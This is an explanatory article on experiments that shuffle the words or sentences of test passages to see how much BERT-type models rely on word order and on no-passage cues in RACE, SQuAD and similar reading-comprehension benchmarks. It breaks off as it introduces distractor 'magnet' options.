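# Do fine-tuned reading models still answer correctly when the passage is shuffled, and what does that show about how they answer?

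## How does a fine-tuned reading model choose an answer, and what does shuffling take away?

In machine reading comprehension, a program answers questions about a passage, either by picking one of several options or by marking a stretch of the passage. Researchers commonly treat the program's score as a measure of how well it understands language. Around 2019, several groups began to test that interpretation by putting the words of the passages in random order and measuring accuracy again. A program that depends on the meaning of sentences should lose most of its accuracy. If accuracy stays high, the interpretation depends on how the model chooses an answer and what shuffling removes.

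### The exam questions

The best-known multiple-choice test in these experiments is *RACE* (Lai, Xie and colleagues, 2017), a collection of English exams for Chinese middle and high school students aged 12 to 18. It has 27,933 passages and 97,687 questions, each with one correct option and three wrong ones, called distractors. On average, a passage has 322 words, a question ten and an option five. An earlier test in the same format, MCTest, had only 500 stories and 2,000 questions, too few to train a large neural network. In most other large datasets of the time, the answer was always a word or phrase from the passage, but the teachers who wrote the RACE questions could word the options as they liked.

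A good question of this kind requires a student to follow the story, as in one sample passage about a girl named Alice. She hands a letter back to the mailman and says she cannot afford the postage. Later she explains to a bystander that she had already learned the sender's news from signs on the envelope. The question is why she handed the letter back. One wrong option, that she had no money for the postage, closely matches her own words. The correct option is that she already knew what the letter contained, which the student learns only from her later explanation.

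Many questions don't require combining several sentences. Crowd workers labelled 500 questions for Lai and colleagues and judged that 15.8% need only word matching, 19.2% require recognising a paraphrase of a single sentence, 33.4% require an inference from one sentence, and 25.8% require combining several. The other 5.8% are ambiguous or lack sufficient information. These are human judgments of what a question requires, and a program may find a simpler way to answer it. The crowd workers answered 73.3% correctly. Lai and colleagues put the human ceiling at 94.5%, the share of questions they judged valid.

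Zyrianova, Kalpakchi and Boye (2023), in *EMBRACE*, later checked the whole high-school test set (1,045 passages with 3,498 questions) and found that a considerable number fail basic requirements. One requirement is that a question should be unanswerable without the text. A question that fails it can still be answered however the passage is shuffled.

### BERT and its relatives

The models in the classic experiments belong to one family, which began at Google with *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018). Training has two stages. Pretraining picks 15% of the tokens (words or pieces of words) in a large body of text, hides most of them, and adjusts the model's parameters until it predicts the originals well from the context on both sides. BERT's text came from books (800 million words) and English Wikipedia (2.5 billion). Fine-tuning then continues training on labelled examples of one task,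 such as the roughly 88,000 training questions of RACE. It changes all the parameters, up to 340 million, and adds very few new ones.

RoBERTa (Liu, Ott and colleagues, 2019) keeps BERT's design but trains it for longer, on about ten times as much text. ALBERT (Lan, Chen and colleagues, 2019) shares one set of weights across all layers, which cuts the "large" version from 334 million parameters to 18 million. On RACE, the best program of 2017 answered 44.1% of the questions correctly. RoBERTa answered 83.2% correctly and the best ALBERT system 89.4%, well above the crowd workers. These models are small and old by 2026 standards, but most of the direct shuffling experiments used them.

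### From passage to answer

Take an invented passage of one sentence: "Ann lent Beth a bicycle because the bus had broken down." Two questions go with it.

- Question 1: "Why was a bicycle needed?" Options: The bus had broken down / The bus was full / The road was closed / The car had no fuel.
- Question 2: "Who lent the bicycle?" Options: Ann / Beth / Both / Neither.

Lin, Zou and Ding (2021), in *Using Adversarial Attacks to Reveal the Statistical Bias*, fine-tuned BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT on RACE and describe a procedure that is the same for all three:

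1. Join the passage, the question and one option into a single sequence, with a special marker at the front and separators between the parts. Four options give four sequences.
2. Run each sequence through the model, which turns every token into a vector. The vector at the opening marker, $C_j$ for option $j$, stands for the sequence as a whole.
3. Multiply that vector by a row of learned weights to get a single number, the option's score: $S_j = W C_j$.
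4. Choose the option with the highest score.

During fine-tuning, a softmax turns the four scores into probabilities, $P_j = e^{S_j} / \sum_k e^{S_k}$, and training raises the probability of the correct option. Each option has its own sequence, so the network can relate an option's words to the words of the passage but not to the other options.

An answer counts as correct if the correct option has the highest of the four scores, whatever the margin. Suppose that on the intact passage the correct option, "The bus had broken down", scores 9 and the best distractor scores 1, and that after shuffling they score 2 and 1. The margin has fallen from 8 to 1, but the answer is still right. Multiple-choice accuracy can therefore stay the same even when shuffling greatly reduces the model's preference for the correct option.

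Extractive models answer by marking a stretch of the passage instead of choosing from options. For SQuAD, a dataset of questions on Wikipedia paragraphs, Devlin and colleagues add two learned vectors to BERT, $a$ for the start of an answer and $b$ for its end. If $T_i$ is the model's output vector for token $i$, the stretch from token $i$ to token $j$ scores $a \cdot T_i + b \cdot T_j$, and the model marks the highest-scoring stretch that does not end before it starts. Because a marked answer can be partly right, the usual measure is F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Precision is the share of marked words that belong to the true answer, and recall is the share of the true answer's words that the model marked. If the true answer to Question 1 is "the bus had broken down" and the model marks "broken down", precision is 2/2, recall is 2/5 and F1, counting every word, is 0.57.

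### Where word order comes in

All three models are transformers, a network design that *Attention Is All You Need* (2017) introduced. Their core operation, self-attention, computes a number for every pair of tokens, and this number governs how much one token's vector contributes to the other's next vector. Without position information, the number depends only on the two vectors, not on the tokens' positions. Dufter, Schmitt and Schütze (2021), in *Position Information in Transformers*, illustrate the problem with "the cat chases the dog", which becomes the unordered collection {the, the, dog, chases, cat}.

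Let the rows of a matrix $X$ be the token vectors, and let $P$ be a matrix that puts the rows in a new order. Reordering $X$ reorders the table of attention weights in the same way, and every later step either works row by row or preserves the new order. The whole network $T$ therefore satisfies $T(PX) = P\,T(X)$, which means it produces the same output vectors in the new order. *On the Geometry of Positional Encodings in Transformers* (Cirrincione, 2026) states this as a theorem and concludes that such a network cannot solve any task in which order matters.

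In a model without position information, the vector $C$ at the opening marker would be identical for the intact and the shuffled passage, and so would all four option scores. Shuffling would therefore leave the model's accuracy exactly the same, so a shuffle test is informative only for a model that has position information.

BERT gets this information from position embeddings. Each position in the sequence has its own learned vector, and the model adds it to the vector of whichever token stands there, along with another vector that marks which part of the input the token belongs to. Leaving that marker and some scaling aside, write $e_i$ for the vector of the token at position $i$, $p_i$ for the vector of the position and $M$ for the learned attention weights. In the first layer the attention number for tokens $i$ and $j$ is then

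$$(e_i + p_i)\,M\,(e_j + p_j)^{\top} = e_i M e_j^{\top} + e_i M p_j^{\top} + p_i M e_j^{\top} + p_i M p_j^{\top}.$$

The first term on the right depends only on the words, so for "bus" and "broken" it has the same value wherever they appear. Shuffling the passage can change only the other three terms. Even with position embeddings, then, part of the computation uses word identity alone. How much of an answer depends on that part has to be measured by experiment.

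BERT-type models carry information about word order. Ravishankar, Abdou and colleagues (2022), in *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)*, trained a simple classifier to tell from the model's vectors for two words which came first in the sentence. It was right 80 to 82% of the time with a normal RoBERTa, and 50 to 53% of the time, about chance, with a RoBERTa pretrained without position embeddings. Pretraining also depends heavily on word order. Haviv, Ram and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information*, trained a RoBERTa-type model without position information and got a perplexity of 147, against about 4 with it. (Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely candidates that remain for each hidden word.) If such a model answers exam questions from shuffled text, it cannot be because the model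 never had access to word order.

The claim that order enters only through position embeddings holds for models such as BERT, in which every token can attend to every other. Cirrincione states the theorem for any transformer, but the proof requires this condition. In GPT-type models, each token attends only to itself and the tokens before it, which provides information about position even without embeddings. When Haviv and colleagues removed the position embeddings from a GPT-type model with 1.3 billion parameters, perplexity rose only from 13.05 to 13.10. They conjecture that the model in effect counts how many tokens precede each one. Zuo, Guerzhoy and Guerzhoy (2025), in *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings*, found another possible source of position information. After a single layer, neighbouring tokens already tend to have more similar vectors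 than distant ones, even in untrained networks.

### Three ways to shuffle a passage

In random order, the bicycle sentence might read "down the Beth because had a bus lent bicycle broken Ann". Question 1 is still easy, because every word of "The bus had broken down" is there and nothing suggests a full bus, a closed road or an empty tank. Question 2 can no longer be answered, since "Beth lent Ann a bicycle because the bus had broken down" contains exactly the same words. It is an order-critical question, meaning its correct answer changes when the same words are rearranged. If a test used both sentences equally often, no person or model reading the shuffled text could expect to score above 50% on this question.

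Experimenters use three main kinds of shuffle. In *Assessing the Benchmarking Capacity of Machine Reading Comprehension Datasets*, Sugawara, Inui and colleagues (2019) applied all three and matched each to a reading skill it should disable.

| Shuffle | What moves | What it destroys | What it keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full word shuffle | All words, across sentence boundaries | Grammar, and which words shared a sentence | The vocabulary of the passage and how often each word occurs |
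| Within-sentence shuffle | Words inside each sentence | Who did what to whom | Which words occur together in a sentence, and the sequence of topics |
| Sentence-order shuffle | Whole sentences | The order of events and links such as "he" or "therefore" | Every sentence, fully readable |

With a one-sentence passage, the first two kinds of shuffle are nearly the same and the third changes nothing. The first two differ once a second sentence follows, such as "Carl sold Dora a piano." After a within-sentence shuffle, Ann and Beth are still near the bicycle, so a model guessing at Question 2 only has to choose between them. After a full word shuffle, Carl or Dora could just as well have owned the bicycle.

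How much word order shuffling removes depends on the details of the procedure. A random arrangement of $n$ words keeps any given pair of neighbours together, in the right order, with probability $1/n$, so a five-word sentence keeps a far larger share of its original pairs, on average, than a thirty-word one. Shuffling whole words also removes less order than shuffling the smaller pieces into which the model splits rare words, because, as Ravishankar and colleagues point out, it leaves the pieces of each word in sequence. For extractive tasks, the correct answer has to stay intact so that the model can select it, so Sugawara and colleagues cut the text into segments as long as the answer and shuffled those. With a five-word answer, the shuffled passage is a series of readable five-word fragments, which preserves more order than the shuffling applied to RACE passages.

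Of BERT and ALBERT, only ALBERT was trained directly to detect sentences that are out of order. Lan and colleagues gave it two consecutive stretches of text and trained it to tell whether they had been swapped. BERT's second pretraining task was to tell whether two stretches follow one another or come from different documents, which can often be judged from the topic alone. A model trained on BERT's task did no better than chance at detecting swaps.

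### Shuffling the test or the training data

In test-time shuffling, a model is fine-tuned on intact passages and tested on shuffled ones. Its accuracy can fall because the shuffled passage no longer contains the answer, or because the answer is still there but the input is unlike anything in the training data. To separate these two causes, Sugawara and colleagues also fine-tuned BERT on shuffled passages and tested it on shuffled passages, which gives a better estimate of how much usable information remains.

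In *What does BERT Learn from Multiple-Choice Reading Comprehension Datasets?*, Si, Wang and colleagues (2019) shuffled the words of the passage, the question or both in the training data instead of the test. The test score therefore measures what a model can learn from examples that keep all their keywords but lose their grammar. With the bicycle passage, such training could still teach a model that the right option tends to share words with the passage, but not who lends and who borrows, because the shuffled passage gives no way to tell whether the answer to Question 2 is Ann or Beth. If the model then answered Question 2 correctly on intact text, the ability would have to come from pretraining.

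## How much accuracy survives when only the test passages are shuffled?

Sugawara and colleagues ran the widest test of this kind, applying all three shuffles to ten datasets. They fine-tuned BERT-large (340 million parameters) on each dataset's intact training examples. Then they shuffled the passages in the dataset's development set (questions kept out of training) and scored the model again, leaving the questions and options unchanged. They ran every shuffle with five random seeds and averaged the scores. On the extractive datasets the variance between runs was at most 0.4, so the choice of random order hardly affected the scores.

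The five multiple-choice datasets are RACE, the older MCTest stories, ARC (science questions), MultiRC (several options can be right, so the model judges each one true or false) and SWAG (the passage is one sentence about a video, and the model picks what happens next). For ARC, MCTest and MultiRC, the model had already been fine-tuned on RACE. The five extractive datasets are two versions of SQuAD, HotpotQA (Wikipedia questions that often need facts from more than one sentence, with irrelevant paragraphs added to the passage), CoQA (questions that form a conversation) and DuoRC (questions about films).

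| Dataset | Chance | Intact | Sentence-order shuffle | Within-sentence shuffle | Full word shuffle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Multiple-choice (accuracy, %)* | | | | | |
| RACE | 25 | 68.8 | 66.8 | 59.7 | 51.7 |
| ARC | 25 | 52.7 | 50.3 | 46.4 | 47.4 |
| MCTest | 25 | 87.8 | 82.5 | 70.6 | 47.2 |
| MultiRC | 50 | 78.0 | 75.6 | 71.4 | 64.3 |
| SWAG | 25 | 85.4 | 85.4 | 80.3 | 78.6 |
| *Extractive (F1, %)* | | | | | |
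| SQuAD 1.1 | – | 91.5 | 90.3 | 62.1 | 35.9 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | – | 81.9 | 80.7 | 64.4 | 52.4 |
| HotpotQA | – | 63.6 | 53.7 | 43.1 | 23.6 |
| CoQA | – | 77.4 | 72.2 | 53.0 | 29.8 |
| DuoRC | – | 58.4 | 56.1 | 35.9 | 25.4 |

### What the exam questions lose

On RACE, the model's accuracy falls from 68.8% to 51.7% under the full word shuffle. An average passage in this experiment has about 327 tokens in 20 sentences, and a random order keeps only about one pair of originally adjacent tokens together. Sugawara and colleagues also sampled twenty questions that the model had answered correctly on intact passages. It still answered 15 of them correctly after the full word shuffle and 17 after the within-sentence shuffle.

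One RACE passage describes Chris Ulmer, a teacher in Florida who begins class by calling up each student for admiration and a high-five. The question is what we can learn about Ulmer, and the right option is that he praises his students one by one. The shuffled version begins "their with and to kids combined", and the rest is no more readable, but the model still chooses correctly. The shuffled passage still contains "admiration", "individually" and "student", which point to the right option, but it also contains "Syona", "video" and "help", which point to the three distractors. The model is therefore doing a little more than choosing any option that matches a word in the passage.

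How large the loss looks depends on where one starts counting. Sugawara and colleagues report falls relative to the intact score, which for RACE gives 24.9%. A model that had lost everything would still score 25% by guessing, though, so a fairer measure of what survives is

$$\frac{A_{\text{shuffled}} - c}{A_{\text{intact}} - c},$$

where $A$ is accuracy and $c$ is chance. For RACE this is $(51.7-25)/(68.8-25) = 0.61$, a loss of 39%. By the same calculation the model keeps 89% of its margin over chance on SWAG, 81% on ARC, 51% on MultiRC and 35% on MCTest. Even chance is a generous floor, because a model can beat it with the passage removed altogether.

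The effect of shuffling varies widely across these datasets. Sugawara and colleagues suggest that MCTest suffers most because its limited vocabulary makes its questions depend more on context. If all four options mention the same few characters and objects, knowing which words occur in the story does little to distinguish them. ARC, by contrast, uses factual texts that seem to depend less on context. It is also the only dataset where accuracy is slightly higher after the full word shuffle (47.4%) than after the within-sentence shuffle (46.4%), so keeping each sentence's words together apparently didn't help the model there.

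### Sentence order matters least

Averaged over all ten datasets, the full word shuffle lowers the score by 38.4% relative to the intact passage, the within-sentence shuffle by 21.5%, and the sentence-order shuffle by 4.6%. *Local Structure Matters Most* (2021) reports a similar pattern on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, where models were sensitive to local order and relatively insensitive to global order.

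The small effect of sentence order is easiest to explain on SQuAD 1.1, where shuffling the sentences lowers F1 only from 91.5 to 90.3. Sugawara and colleagues cite an earlier finding that more than 90% of its questions need only a single sentence. Shuffling leaves that sentence intact, so the result is almost no evidence of whether the model can read it. The drop is largest on HotpotQA, at 15.6%. Its passages average 48 sentences from several paragraphs, and a sentence that begins with "He" is of little use once it is separated from the paragraph that names him.

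The within-sentence shuffle leaves the last token of each sentence in place. That token is usually a full stop, so the passage still shows where each sentence ends. SWAG gives a rough idea of how much keeping that token matters. Its passages have only one sentence, so the two word shuffles differ almost only in whether the last token can move, and the scores are 80.3% and 78.6%.

### The SQuAD 2.0 trap

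The full word shuffle appears to do much less harm on SQuAD 2.0 than on SQuAD 1.1. The score falls by 36% on the newer version and 61% on the older one, although both use the same kind of Wikipedia paragraph. Most of that apparent robustness comes from questions that have no answer.

In *Know What You Don't Know*, Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018) created SQuAD 2.0 by having crowd workers add questions that look answerable from the paragraph but aren't. For example, one paragraph mentions a 1937 treaty on whale hunting and the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940. A question asks for the name of the 1937 treaty, which the paragraph never gives, and the eagle act is a tempting wrong answer. On unanswerable questions, abstaining earns full marks and any other response earns zero. Of the 11,873 development questions, 5,945 are unanswerable, so a program that always abstains scores 50.1.

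BERT can abstain because Devlin and colleagues treat "no answer" as a stretch of text that starts and ends at the opening marker. Its score is $a \cdot C + b \cdot C$, where $a$ is the start vector, $b$ is the end vector and $C$ is the marker's vector. The model selects a real stretch only if the best one beats this score by more than a set threshold. If shuffling lowers the scores of the real stretches enough, the model returns "no answer".

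Sugawara and colleagues give the results for the two kinds of question separately:

| Passage | Answerable questions (F1) | Unanswerable questions (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 82.6 | 79.9 |
| Sentence-order shuffle | 78.4 | 81.9 |
| Within-sentence shuffle | 38.8 | 90.2 |
| Full word shuffle | 9.1 | 95.5 |

After the full word shuffle, the model finds almost none of the answers. Its score on the unanswerable questions rises at the same time, although nobody would suppose that it understands them better in scrambled text. It abstains on nearly everything, and on half of the questions that happens to be correct. The total is

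$$\frac{5928 \times 9.1 + 5945 \times 95.5}{11873} = 52.4,$$

and the unanswerable questions supply 47.8 of those points. On intact passages the model was 31.8 points ahead of a program that always abstains. On shuffled ones it is 2.3 points ahead, so about 7% of its advantage survives, where the raw totals would suggest 64%.

The 9.1 on SQuAD 2.0's answerable questions can understate how much accuracy survives. Those questions came from SQuAD 1.1, where a model must always select an answer from the passage, and there the same shuffle leaves an F1 of 35.9. The development sets are not identical and the two models had different training data, but the questions are of the same kind. Much of the drop to 9.1 therefore probably occurs because the model declines to answer when it could sometimes have found the right words. Declining is reasonable when a passage no longer states anything, but it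 means that a total score on a dataset with unanswerable questions cannot show how much reading ability survived.

### Why extraction suffers more

Across the five extractive datasets, the full word shuffle costs 55.6% of the score on average. Across the five multiple-choice datasets, it costs 21.3%.

Differences in the scoring floor do not account for this gap between multiple-choice and extractive losses. Counting only accuracy above chance raises the average multiple-choice loss from 21.3% to about 37%. But the extractive average also rises, to about 67%, when SQuAD 2.0 is scored only above what a program that always abstains would get. Together, these corrections narrow the gap from 34 percentage points to about 30.

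If anything, the extractive passages received a milder shuffle, because Sugawara and colleagues moved segments as long as the correct answer instead of single words. The damage therefore varies between questions about the same passage. The method also gives the correct answer a small advantage, since the cuts never split it but can split a competing name or date.

Extractive models lose more accuracy partly because they have more wrong answers to choose from. A multiple-choice model only has to score the correct option above three others (or, in MultiRC, make a single true-or-false judgment). An extractive model has to pick the right start and end positions in the passage, and an average SQuAD 1.1 passage of 148 tokens contains $148 \times 149 / 2 = 11{,}026$ possible spans. If shuffling weakens the signal for the right answer equally in both tasks, a wrong answer is far more likely to outscore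 it in the extractive task. F1 reduces the measured loss a little by giving credit for partial overlap.

The other reason is that extractive models seem to rely on which words stand close together. *Making Neural QA as Simple as Possible but not Simpler* (Weissenborn, Wiese and Seiffe, 2017) describes a simple rule for finding an answer, which is to choose a span of the right type (a date for "when", a person for "who") close to the important words of the question. In the paper's example, the question is when building took place on St. Kazimierz Church, and the passage lists Krasinski Palace (1677-1683), Wilanow Palace (1677-1696) and St. Kazimierz Church (1688-1692). The rule works here because the correct date is next to the church's name. After a full word shuffle, all three dates remain but nothing connects any of them to the church, so a model that looks for a date can only guess among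 the three.

Weissenborn and colleagues checked 50 correct answers from their own SQuAD model, and this rule covered 44 of them. It also accounted for 35 of 55 errors. Their model predates BERT, so the figures do not apply directly to BERT. But Sugawara and colleagues' results are what one would expect if BERT did something similar. BERT scores 62.1 on SQuAD 1.1 after the within-sentence shuffle, which keeps the date in the same sentence as the church, and 35.9 after the full word shuffle.

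A multiple-choice model gets the answer's wording for free, in the option itself, and needs only enough evidence in the passage to prefer it. Two of Sugawara and colleagues' other tests support this account of the difference:

- They deleted everything except the sentences that share the most words with the question. On SQuAD 1.1 this left an F1 of 68.5, nearly double the score with the whole passage in random order. On RACE it left 52.1%, almost exactly the same as the full word shuffle. A little readable text was therefore worth much more than a complete but scrambled vocabulary for extraction, and worth no more for the exam questions. (HotpotQA is an exception among the extractive datasets, presumably because its questions need several sentences.)
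- They replaced every word in the passage and question with a code for its part of speech and an identifying number, and fine-tuned BERT on the result. It still reached 61.2 F1 on SQuAD 1.1, from patterns of repeated codes alone. On RACE it reached 26.1%, which is about chance. With no actual words in the passage, a model has no way to connect "admiration" with "praises".

The two tasks depend on different information, and a full word shuffle removes more of what extraction needs. A small loss on RACE is therefore not evidence that the model reads exam passages better than Wikipedia paragraphs. On CoQA, a model can also get some answers right by guessing, because about a fifth of the questions are yes-or-no questions.

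### Do longer passages make sentence order matter more?

Shuffling sentences had little effect on accuracy for most of the ten datasets, but the losses were larger in a second experiment. In *What do Models Learn from Question Answering Datasets?*, Sen and Saffari (2020) fine-tuned the smaller BERT-base (110 million parameters) on five extractive datasets and shuffled the sentences of the test passages. The datasets were SQuAD 2.0; NewsQA, which uses CNN articles; TriviaQA, which pairs trivia questions with Wikipedia documents; Natural Questions, whose questions come from Google searches; and QuAC, in which one crowd worker asks another questions about a Wikipedia article.

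| Dataset | Average passage length (words) | Intact F1 | Shuffled F1 | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 96 | 73.5 | 64.5 | 88% |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 120 | 75.6 | 70.5 | 93% |
| QuAC | 395 | 33.3 | 32.4 | 97% |
| NewsQA | 709 | 60.1 | 48.2 | 80% |
| TriviaQA | 746 | 58.7 | 38.7 | 66% |

Sen and Saffari point to passage length, since the two datasets with passages of more than 700 words lose the most accuracy. The way BERT handles long texts may explain this. Their model could take in only 384 tokens at once, so it processed a long document through overlapping windows, each starting 128 tokens after the last. A short passage fits in one window however its sentences are ordered, but shuffling a long one can move a sentence that explains the answer into a different window from the answer itself.

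Passage length cannot fully explain these differences, however. Natural Questions has the shortest passages, yet its score drops by 12%, more than the scores on SQuAD or QuAC. DuoRC passages average 691 tokens in Sugawara and colleagues' experiment, yet the score drops by only 4%. QuAC's stable score is weak evidence either way, because Sen and Saffari left out the earlier turns of each conversation, which made many questions hard to interpret, and the model scored only 20.3 on the answerable questions even before the shuffle. All five datasets include unanswerable questions, and the shuffled scores combine these with the answerable ones, so the problem with SQuAD 2.0 may be masking some of the drop here too.

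Shuffling also moves the answer, which could lower accuracy if models rely on its position. Sen and Saffari conclude from their results that models do not, but a model can learn to. In *Look at the First Sentence*, Ko, Lee and colleagues (2020) trained BERT only on SQuAD questions whose answer is in the first sentence. It then scored 85.8 F1 on test questions of that kind and 12.1 on all others. With the full training set, it scored 88.7 and 88.6, which supports Sen and Saffari's conclusion for SQuAD. Ko and colleagues did not test TriviaQA, so reliance on position could still explain part of the unusually large loss on that dataset.

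Shuffling only the test passages lowers accuracy by an amount that depends on the shuffle and the task. Reordering whole sentences usually lowers the score by a few percent, while scrambling every word lowers it by more than half for extractive models and by about a fifth for multiple-choice models. After the full word shuffle, the model still scores above chance on all five multiple-choice datasets, and by more than 20 points on four of them.

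## How much of the surviving accuracy comes from the passage at all?

A model can beat chance with only the question and the options, so part of the accuracy that survives a shuffle may not depend on the passage. The model's accuracy without the passage, called the no-passage baseline, is therefore a better floor than chance.

### Taking the passage away

Sugawara and colleagues deleted every word of the passage from the test examples and ran the same fine-tuned BERT-large that they had used for the shuffles. In a further run, they deleted the question as well. On RACE, accuracy fell from 68.8% to 41.0% without the passage, and to 34.9% with only the four answer options.

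Guessing accounts for 25 points of the 51.7% accuracy under the full word shuffle. The options add 9.9 points, the question adds 6.1, and the shuffled passage adds only the remaining 10.7. Restoring the word order adds another 17.1.

The intact passage is therefore worth 68.8 − 41.0 = 27.8 points. Säuberli and Clematide (2024), in *Automatic Generation and Evaluation of Reading Comprehension Test Items*, use the same kind of difference to judge exam questions and call it "text informativity". The share of the passage's contribution that survives a shuffle is

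$$\frac{A_{\text{shuffled}} - A_{\text{no passage}}}{A_{\text{intact}} - A_{\text{no passage}}}.$$

Sugawara and colleagues do not calculate this share, but it follows from their scores. For RACE under the full word shuffle it is (51.7 − 41.0)/(68.8 − 41.0), or about 38%, although the raw score keeps 75% of its value. The same calculation for all five multiple-choice datasets gives:

| Dataset | Accuracy without passage (%) | Without passage or question (%) | Raw score kept, full word shuffle | Passage's contribution kept, full word shuffle | Within-sentence shuffle | Sentence-order shuffle |
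|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RACE | 41.0 | 34.9 | 75% | 38% | 67% | 93% |
| ARC | 40.3 | 29.9 | 90% | 57% | 49% | 81% |
| MCTest | 32.5 | 35.3 | 54% | 27% | 69% | 90% |
| MultiRC | 61.7 | 57.2 | 82% | 16% | 60% | 85% |
| SWAG | 71.7 | 62.1 | 92% | 50% | 63% | 100% |

Accounting for the no-passage score changes the result most for MultiRC. The model scores 78.0% with the intact passage, 64.3% with the shuffled one and 61.7% with none, so the intact passage adds 16.3 points and the shuffled one only 2.6. ARC also appears robust to shuffling because the intact passage adds only 12.4 points there, which leaves little to lose.

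Sentence order still has little effect when measured against the stricter floor. Shuffling the words within each sentence also preserves about two thirds of the passage's contribution to accuracy on RACE, so much of what the model gets from the passage does not depend on word order within sentences.

### A missing passage is also unfamiliar

The calculation assumes that the model can get no more than 41.0% from RACE's questions and options alone. The true figure may be higher, because the model never had to answer without a passage during fine-tuning. Such scores can also be rough. On MCTest, accuracy is slightly higher with both the passage and the question deleted (35.3%) than with only the passage deleted (32.5%), even though the model has less information.

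For SWAG, Sugawara and colleagues also trained a model without the passage and tested it in the same way. It scored 74.9%, against 71.7% for the model trained with passages. The 3.2-point difference lowers the surviving share from 50% to 35%.

In *STARC*, Berzak, Malmaud and Levy (2020) trained and tested RoBERTa-large on RACE without passages. It scored 47.1% with the questions and options, and 40.0% with the options alone. If BERT-large could also reach 47.1% without passages, only 21% of the passage's contribution would survive the full word shuffle. But RoBERTa-large is the stronger model (it scores 82.9% with the passage), so its accuracy without passages is probably higher than BERT-large's. The 51.7% may also be too low because shuffled passages are unfamiliar input, and correcting for that would raise the surviving share. The 38% is therefore best treated as a rough estimate. MultiRC's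 16% is even less certain, since it would fall to zero if accuracy without the passage were three points higher.

Si and colleagues approached the problem from the training side. They removed the passages from BERT-large's training examples but left the test examples intact:

| Dataset | Chance | Always pick the longest option | Trained on options only | Trained on questions and options | Trained normally |
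|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RACE, middle school | 25.0 | 29.1 | 41.9 | 48.1 | 75.6 |
| RACE, high school | 25.0 | 29.2 | 45.3 | 51.5 | 64.7 |
| MCScript | 50.0 | 55.0 | 72.5 | 76.8 | 87.7 |
| DREAM | 33.3 | 34.3 | 41.5 | 41.9 | 62.8 |

MCScript consists of stories about everyday activities with two options per question, and DREAM consists of dialogues from English exams. The model trained without passages but had them at test time and may have made some use of them, so these are not pure no-passage scores. Still, they show how much a model can learn about picking the right option without a text to learn from. On the high-school questions, training without passages recovers two thirds of the normal model's margin over chance.

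### Knowledge from outside the passage

Some reading questions have answers that an educated person already knows. *World Knowledge in Multiple Choice Reading Comprehension* (Liusie, Raina and Gales, 2022) gives examples from RACE++, an extended version of RACE that includes college-level exams. One question is "What is Google used mainly for?", and the answer is searching for information. Another has the name of Mina's sister as its answer, and one of the four options is David, which a reader can rule out without the passage.

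To measure how common this is, Liusie and colleagues fine-tuned ELECTRA-large, another BERT-type model, leaving out different parts of the input in both training and testing. Besides RACE++, they used COSMOSQA, which tests common sense, and ReClor, which has graduate-level logical reasoning questions. Chance accuracy is 25% on all three datasets.

| Training data → test data | Options only | Question and options | Passage, question and options |
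|---|---|---|---|
| RACE++ → RACE++ | 41.8 | 57.3 | 85.0 |
| COSMOSQA → COSMOSQA | 57.4 | 68.5 | 84.5 |
| ReClor → ReClor | 49.0 | 51.8 | 69.8 |
| RACE++ → COSMOSQA | 21.4 | 54.0 | 70.1 |

The last row is the best evidence for world knowledge. A model trained on RACE++ options alone scores below chance on COSMOSQA, but adding the question raises its accuracy to 54.0%, still without a passage from either dataset. General knowledge of which answers fit which questions could produce that result, whereas a quirk in how one group of teachers wrote their options hardly could. On ReClor, by contrast, adding the question improves accuracy by less than three points over the options alone, and a model trained on ReClor's options alone scores only 26.1% on RACE++. Most of the passage-free accuracy on ReClor seems to depend on something particular to that dataset.

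An average cannot tell which questions are guessable, so Liusie and colleagues also computed an "effective number of options" for each one. Let $P(y)$ be the probability that the passage-free model gives to option $y$. Then

$$\mathcal{N} = 2^{\mathcal{H}}, \qquad \mathcal{H} = -\sum_{y} P(y)\log_2 P(y).$$

$\mathcal{H}$ is the entropy, a measure of uncertainty. If all four options get a probability of 1/4, $\mathcal{H}$ is 2 and $\mathcal{N}$ is 4, so the question and options have not narrowed the choice. If two options get 1/2 each, $\mathcal{N}$ is 2. If one option gets 0.97 and the others 0.01 each, $\mathcal{N}$ is about 1.2. $\mathcal{N}$ is meaningful only if the probabilities are realistic, so Liusie and colleagues first rescaled them until the model's average confidence matched its accuracy.

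A well-made reading question should have a value near 4. On RACE++, many questions have values near 1, and the model usually answers these correctly. Many others fall between 2 and 3, where the question alone lets the model rule out one or two distractors but not determine the answer.

Three graduate students then answered the 100 questions with the lowest values and the 100 with the highest, also without passages. They got 92% of the low-value questions and 32% of the high-value ones right, while the model got 99% and 24%. People can usually guess the answer when the model is most certain, as we would expect if both rely on common knowledge.

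Across RACE as a whole, however, people and RoBERTa show no tendency to guess the same questions correctly. Berzak and colleagues paid people recruited online to guess answers without the passage, and these people were right about 39% of the time. RoBERTa was right 47% of the time. Both were right on 18% of the questions, which is the overlap expected if their correct guesses were unrelated (0.39 × 0.47). This is compatible with the graduate students' results, because the 200 questions they answered came from the extremes of a test set of 5,642. Common knowledge explains the most guessable questions, but much of the model's other success without a passage must come from cues that people don't use. Berzak and colleagues suspect that these cues are regularities in the training questions and answers that are hard for a person to spot.

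Liusie and colleagues also estimated how much the passage matters to each question, by subtracting the model's entropy with the passage from its entropy without it. On the 50 questions where this difference was largest, the passage raised the students' accuracy by about 70 points. On the 50 where it was smallest, the passage raised the students' accuracy by less than 25 points and the model's by only 3. A shuffle test that mixes both kinds of question gives an average that may describe neither well. Running it only on questions where the passage matters would be more informative.

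### Habits of option writing

The other source of accuracy without the passage is the answer options. Exam writers have habits that may make right answers differ from wrong ones in wording, tone or length. Always picking the longest option gains only about four points over chance on RACE, far less than BERT gains after training on the options alone.

Lin and colleagues tested for such preferences with options that could not be right. They collected 8,372 options from 600 RACE passages and added each to 346 questions about other passages as an extra answer. For each added option, they calculated an interference score, the share of questions on which the model scored it above all four original options. If a model used the passage to choose answers, every interference score would be near zero.

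Most had a score above zero, and a few reached about 0.8. The highest scores went to options such as "all the above", but ordinary statements could also score well. "The passage doesn't tell us the end of the story of the movie" beat all four real options about a third of the time, averaged over the models. Lin and colleagues call such options magnets. They then replaced one distractor in every RACE test question with a magnet, leaving the passage, the question and the correct option as they were:

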